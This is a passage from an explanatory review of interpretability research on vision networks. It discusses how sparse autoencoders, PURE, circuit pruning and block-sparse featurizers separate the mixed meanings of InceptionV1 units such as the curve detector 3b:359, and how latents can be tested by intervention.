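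Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, largely avoid this problem by grouping images according to what drives the unit. For each of the top 100 images, they calculate how much every unit *i* in the previous layer contributed to the activation of unit *k*:

contribution of *i* = *a*(*i*) · ∂*a*(*k*)/∂*a*(*i*)

The second factor is how fast the activation of *k* changes as the activation of *i* changes. If *i* feeds *k* directly and *k* is active, this rate is the weight between them. The Circuits researchers used the same products to find out why photographs of clocks excited 3b:379. The method then sorts the images into a fixed number of groups with similar contributions.

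Suppose 4e:55 responded only to a shared layout, through one input unit with a weight of 2. A cat's face and the front of a car might both excite that input to 4, so it would contribute 8 in both cases. Fur and metal would excite other units in mixed4d, but those units would contribute nothing because their weights into 4e:55 would be zero. The cat and the car would therefore have identical contributions. If fur and metal drove 4e:55 separately, the contributions would come from different inputs.

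Dreyer and colleagues found a real example of the difference between the two methods. One of their units responds to vegetation on the horizon, and some of its top photographs also contain aeroplanes or boats. These objects greatly change the whole layer's activations but have little to do with why the unit fires.

They tested units in the next-to-last layer of three ResNets, not InceptionV1. One unit's images separated into lipstick and boars. Using the model CLIP to measure how alike images are, they found that their groups were more distinct than groups based on activations. But their main tests divided every unit into two groups, which would split even a pure unit, so the size of the gap between the groups is better evidence of polysemanticity than the number of groups.

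Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, trace a unit's inputs through all the earlier layers. They estimate how much each connection between two channels affects the unit, then keep only those with the largest effects. When they use only one kind of image for the estimates, they get a smaller circuit for that kind. They obtained separate circuits this way for the terriers and the metal objects that excite one polysemantic unit.

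The pruning was tested on 60 randomly chosen convolutional filters from each of several networks, including Inception. The test compared each filter's original activations with those of its pruned circuit on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class. In one AlexNet case, keeping 13 of the 12,864 earlier connections was enough for the two sets of activations to stay highly correlated.

A high correlation can hide the loss of a rare meaning. Suppose that, out of 2,000 photographs, a unit responds equally to 20 of dogs and two of cars, and to none of the rest. A circuit that responded only to the dogs would still have a correlation of 0.95 with the original. Checking a mixed unit therefore requires testing each meaning separately.

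Nobody appears to have published a split of 4e:55, 3b:359 or conv2d1:44 by any of these methods. The double curve detector 3b:359 would be a good place to start, because drawings of curves can excite it at each of its two orientations separately. If the unit combines two curve detectors, the two sets of drawings should excite it through mostly different units in mixed3a. Heavy overlap between those units would suggest that it detects something the curves have in common.

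### Settings, chance and untrained networks

The latents an SAE finds depend partly on its settings, as the splits of 3b:359 showed, so counting latents is a poor way to estimate the number of features.

Other methods have the same problem. O'Mahony and colleagues examined a unit that responds to underwater scenes. A strict threshold for grouping the images produced separate concepts for scuba divers and general underwater scenes, such as coral, while a looser threshold merged them. O'Mahony and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the user, which is reasonable for describing a unit but means that the method can't determine how many meanings the unit has.

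The settings matter less for deciding whether the meanings are related. Divers and coral are both underwater, whether or not a method separates them. A loose enough threshold would also merge apples with sports scenes, though they have little in common. All the known parts of 3b:376, the boundary detector that prefers fur, are boundaries, and that matters more than the exact number of latents.

Chance can also affect the latents, because training starts from random weights. Two SAEs might reconstruct a layer equally well with different dictionaries. To test this, one could train several SAEs with the same settings and check which directions recur. This would take fairly little compute for conv2d1, where Gorton's dictionary has only 256 latents. If the colour-contrast component of conv2d1:44 appeared in every run and one of its gradient components appeared in only one, the colour-contrast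 component would be much more credible.

A component that recurs across runs can still be an artifact. The L1 penalty favours a single latent for common combinations, such as fur at a boundary, and would do so in every run. Recurrence therefore helps to rule out chance, but detecting a bias in the method would need a different check, such as comparison with PURE.

An untrained network would be another useful baseline. Even units with random weights can respond more to some edges or colours than to others, and photographs contain plenty of both, so an SAE might find readable latents in a network that has learned nothing. If so, the readability of a latent from InceptionV1 would be weak evidence that training created the corresponding feature.

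*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* makes a comparison of this kind, though not for SAEs. It counts how many units switch on or off between the activations for two images, and divides that count by the distance between the activations. In a trained image classifier, this ratio was slightly lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes. The untrained network did not have this pattern. The difference grew towards the output, as one would expect if later layers represent the classes more directly.

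As a baseline, one could randomize InceptionV1's weights, train an SAE on the resulting activations, and have people rate latents from the trained and randomized networks without knowing which was which. This baseline would probably matter most for simple colour and edge latents in the first layers. It seems less likely to cast doubt on the latents for the missing curve orientations, because Gorton measured their responses to drawn curves of known orientation and radius. Still, it would be better to run the same drawings through an untrained network than to assume that it has no such latents.

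### Are the latents themselves clean?

In blind comparisons, raters found latents more interpretable than single neurons, at least in vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them, a very different design from InceptionV1's. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 640 sets of pictures per layer, some for latents and some for single neurons. Without knowing which kind they were seeing, raters judged whether each set was interpretable. Both the authors and 16 people from outside the field rated latents higher in every layer.

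The advantage may be smaller in InceptionV1. Kim and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, a running total to which each part of the transformer adds its output. No ReLU acts directly on the numbers in this total, so features are less likely to line up with them than with the units of a convolutional network. The ratings also relied on the images that most activated each latent or neuron, which can hide a weaker second meaning.

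A higher average rating also doesn't mean that every latent is monosemantic. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, to recognize aircraft, then trained an SAE on its activations. The SAE reconstructed the activations on test images very accurately, explaining 99.8 per cent of their variance. Yet Sharma found that some latents were polysemantic and that others combined an aircraft part with its surroundings.

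Even some of the eight latents that Sharma selected as interpretable had secondary responses. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to the area around the engines, and all of its top images showed Boeing 737s. The latent may respond to two separate parts, or it may detect 737s and respond wherever the evidence is strongest. If it detects 737s, it would be fairly pure, but "landing gear" would be the wrong label.

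Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a similar problem in DINOv2, a vision transformer. They looked for a latent that responds to Brazil and found one that fired for Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. The choice of photographs can therefore mislead people about latents as well as units.

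Gorton sampled photographs from ten activation levels, which gives some protection against such mistakes in the early layers of InceptionV1. A stronger test would be to choose latents at random, hide their labels, and ask people to sort the photographs from all ten levels by theme. This would show how many of the latents that replace a mixed unit are themselves mixed.

### One continuous curve feature or many detectors?

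The latents at the missing curve orientations could all be clean without being separate features, because an SAE has to divide a continuous range of orientations somewhere and the number of pieces may be arbitrary.

Suppose a layer represents a curve's orientation as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has *n* latents evenly spaced around the circle. If the curve matches one latent exactly, reconstructing it incurs a penalty of λ. If it falls halfway between two adjacent latents, both must be active, and the total penalty rises to λ/cos(180°/*n*).

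| Latents around the circle | Highest penalty for a curve |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41λ |
| 8 | 1.08λ |
| 16 | 1.02λ |
| 32 | 1.005λ |

The highest penalty falls with each doubling, so the circle doesn't determine how many latents there should be. But the reductions quickly become small. Going from 16 to 32 latents lowers the highest penalty by only about 1.5 per cent, and the SAE could often do better by using the extra latents for something else. This simple case supports the objection that the number of latents is arbitrary, but it doesn't suggest that an SAE will keep dividing curves forever.

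Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that SAEs trained on synthetic curved shapes can represent them in several ways. In "shattering", each latent covers its own small part of the shape. In "compact capture", a few latents jointly serve as coordinates for the whole shape. In "dilution", which lies between these, latents cover partly overlapping regions of different sizes.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, found dilution in real networks. Its examples come from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a continuous representation of temperature. Its researchers recovered such representations by grouping latents that tend to fire together. By this account, a latent can have an accurate label and still be a fragment of a larger feature.

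Fel and colleagues make this argument about curves in InceptionV1. They attribute the many curve latents to the method, calling them "an artifact of the featurizer". Their block-sparse featurizer represented curves at all orientations with a single block of 16 directions. A circle needs only two dimensions, so they investigated what the rest of the block represented.

They drew a curve, rotated it through a full turn, and measured the block's contribution at each angle. They divided the contribution into Fourier components, from one cycle per turn upwards. Any repeating pattern can be divided this way, so the higher components might have been noise. To check, they kept the one-cycle part of the input, replaced the rest with equally strong random noise, and passed the modified input through the same block.

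The first three rows of the table give their results as percentages of the variation over a full turn. The last row is a calculation for an invented set of separate curve detectors.

| Response | One cycle | Two cycles | Three cycles | Four cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Contribution from the block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| One-cycle input with added noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
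| Invented separate detectors | 55.4 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 1.9 |

The noise produced almost none of the higher components, so they evidently come from how the network responds to curves. But this check doesn't rule out separate detectors, because the independent units in the invented set together produce substantial two- and three-cycle components. Each of those units responds most to its own orientation, and its response falls linearly to zero at 60 degrees on either side.

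The higher components therefore can't show whether the layer has one continuous feature or a ring of overlapping detectors. These may be two descriptions of the same activations. Even if there is one continuous feature, the separate detectors are real in the sense that the next layer can weight each unit differently.

Fel and colleagues use the two-cycle component to explain curve units that respond similarly to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. This explanation fits 3b:359 neatly only if the unit's two preferred orientations are about 180 degrees apart. If they differ by some other angle, the unit would need a particular mixture of components to produce its two peaks, which is possible but hardly simpler than saying that the unit combines two curve detectors.

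The broader evidence for blocks comes from synthetic data and other networks. Fel and colleagues built synthetic activations by adding points drawn from line segments, circles, spheres and other shapes. A single block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for the SAE. The test favours blocks because the researchers designed the data to have the structure that blocks assume.

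They also compared the methods on DINOv3, a vision transformer, by how many bits each needed to describe its activations to a fixed accuracy. Blocks can save bits when identifying what is active. For example, identifying two active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 19 bits, while identifying the same six directions individually out of 3,000 takes about 60, if each block has three directions. Describing the coordinates inside the blocks uses up some of that saving, but blocks still gave shorter descriptions overall. They used about three dimensions each on average.

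These results make multidimensional features plausible in vision models but don't establish how common such features are in InceptionV1. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a featurizer as a hypothesis about how a network organizes its representations, and they don't expect block sparsity to be the right assumption everywhere.

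### Changing a latent and measuring the effect

Photographs and drawings can show what activates a latent, but not whether the network uses it. Stevens and colleagues therefore change latents inside a running model and compare its outputs. Their procedure is:

1. Use the SAE to reconstruct the activations *x* as *x̂*.
2. Record the reconstruction error, *e* = *x* − *x̂*.
3. Change the activation of the chosen latent.
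4. Reconstruct the activations with the changed value.
5. Add the original error *e* back.
6. Run the rest of the model on both versions and compare the outputs.

If latent *i* changes from *f*ᵢ to *f*ᵢ′, the new activations are

*x*′ = *x* + (*f*ᵢ′ − *f*ᵢ) · *d*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the latent's direction. Everything else in the sum cancels. This is important because a model might perform worse on reconstructed activations even without any change to a latent. Adding the error back ensures that the comparison measures only the chosen change.

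Stevens and colleagues report that changing latents for bird markings altered a model's classification of the species in predictable ways. In a task where the model labels each region of an image, they could suppress concepts such as sand or grass while preserving the rest of the scene. These experiments are good evidence that some SAE directions affect outputs in ways that fit their labels, but they used vision transformers and don't validate any particular latent in InceptionV1.

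In the aircraft study, Sharma suppresses a latent either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions, and compares the effect with that of suppressing a random latent. Sharma doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so Sharma also measures how much reconstruction alone changes the output. Separate tests compare blurring the part of the photograph that activates the latent with blurring a random part. Sharma concludes that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several latents and positions, so a small effect from suppressing one latent doesn't show that its label is wrong.

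Kim and colleagues also tested connections between latents. They removed latents from one layer of a vision transformer and measured how much this weakened later latents in the circuit they had traced. The traced circuits scored 54.5 per cent on this measure, compared with 35.6 per cent for randomly chosen ones. In a separate test, circuits made of latents accounted for the model's output better than circuits made of neurons (94 per cent against 61 per cent). This suggests that SAEs can make a transformer's computation easier to describe, as Gorton and Bozoukov hoped they would for InceptionV1.

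Removing a single latent and measuring the class scores would test its label more directly than Bozoukov's experiment, which is the closest to such a test in the InceptionV1 studies described above. He removed a whole activation vector, which contains many latents, and followed the effect only as far as the next layer.

The procedure would need a small adjustment for InceptionV1, whose unit activations can't be negative. Suppose one latent contributes 4 to a unit and another contributes −1, for an activation of 3. Removing the first latent would leave the unit at −1, which the next layer never receives in normal use. Researchers could set such values to zero or reduce the latent only partway, and check whether the choice affects the result.

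Researchers should also look for effects that the label does not predict. If a latent labelled "dog" also represents cars, suppressing it on photographs of dogs will lower the scores for dogs, just as it would if the latent represented only dogs. The difference should appear on photographs of cars, where a dog-only latent would be inactive, but suppressing the mixed one would change the scores if the network uses the car signal.

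Researchers could test 3b:359 with drawings of the two curves that excite it. They could subtract the part of its activation that the SAE assigns to one orientation, leave the rest of the layer unchanged, and record the responses of the circle and spiral detectors in later layers, then repeat this for the other orientation. If the two subtractions affected detectors for different shapes, the network would be using 3b:359 for both curves. If neither had much effect, later layers might be relying on other curve units, and the two meanings of 3b:359 would matter less for the network's computation than for labeling the unit.
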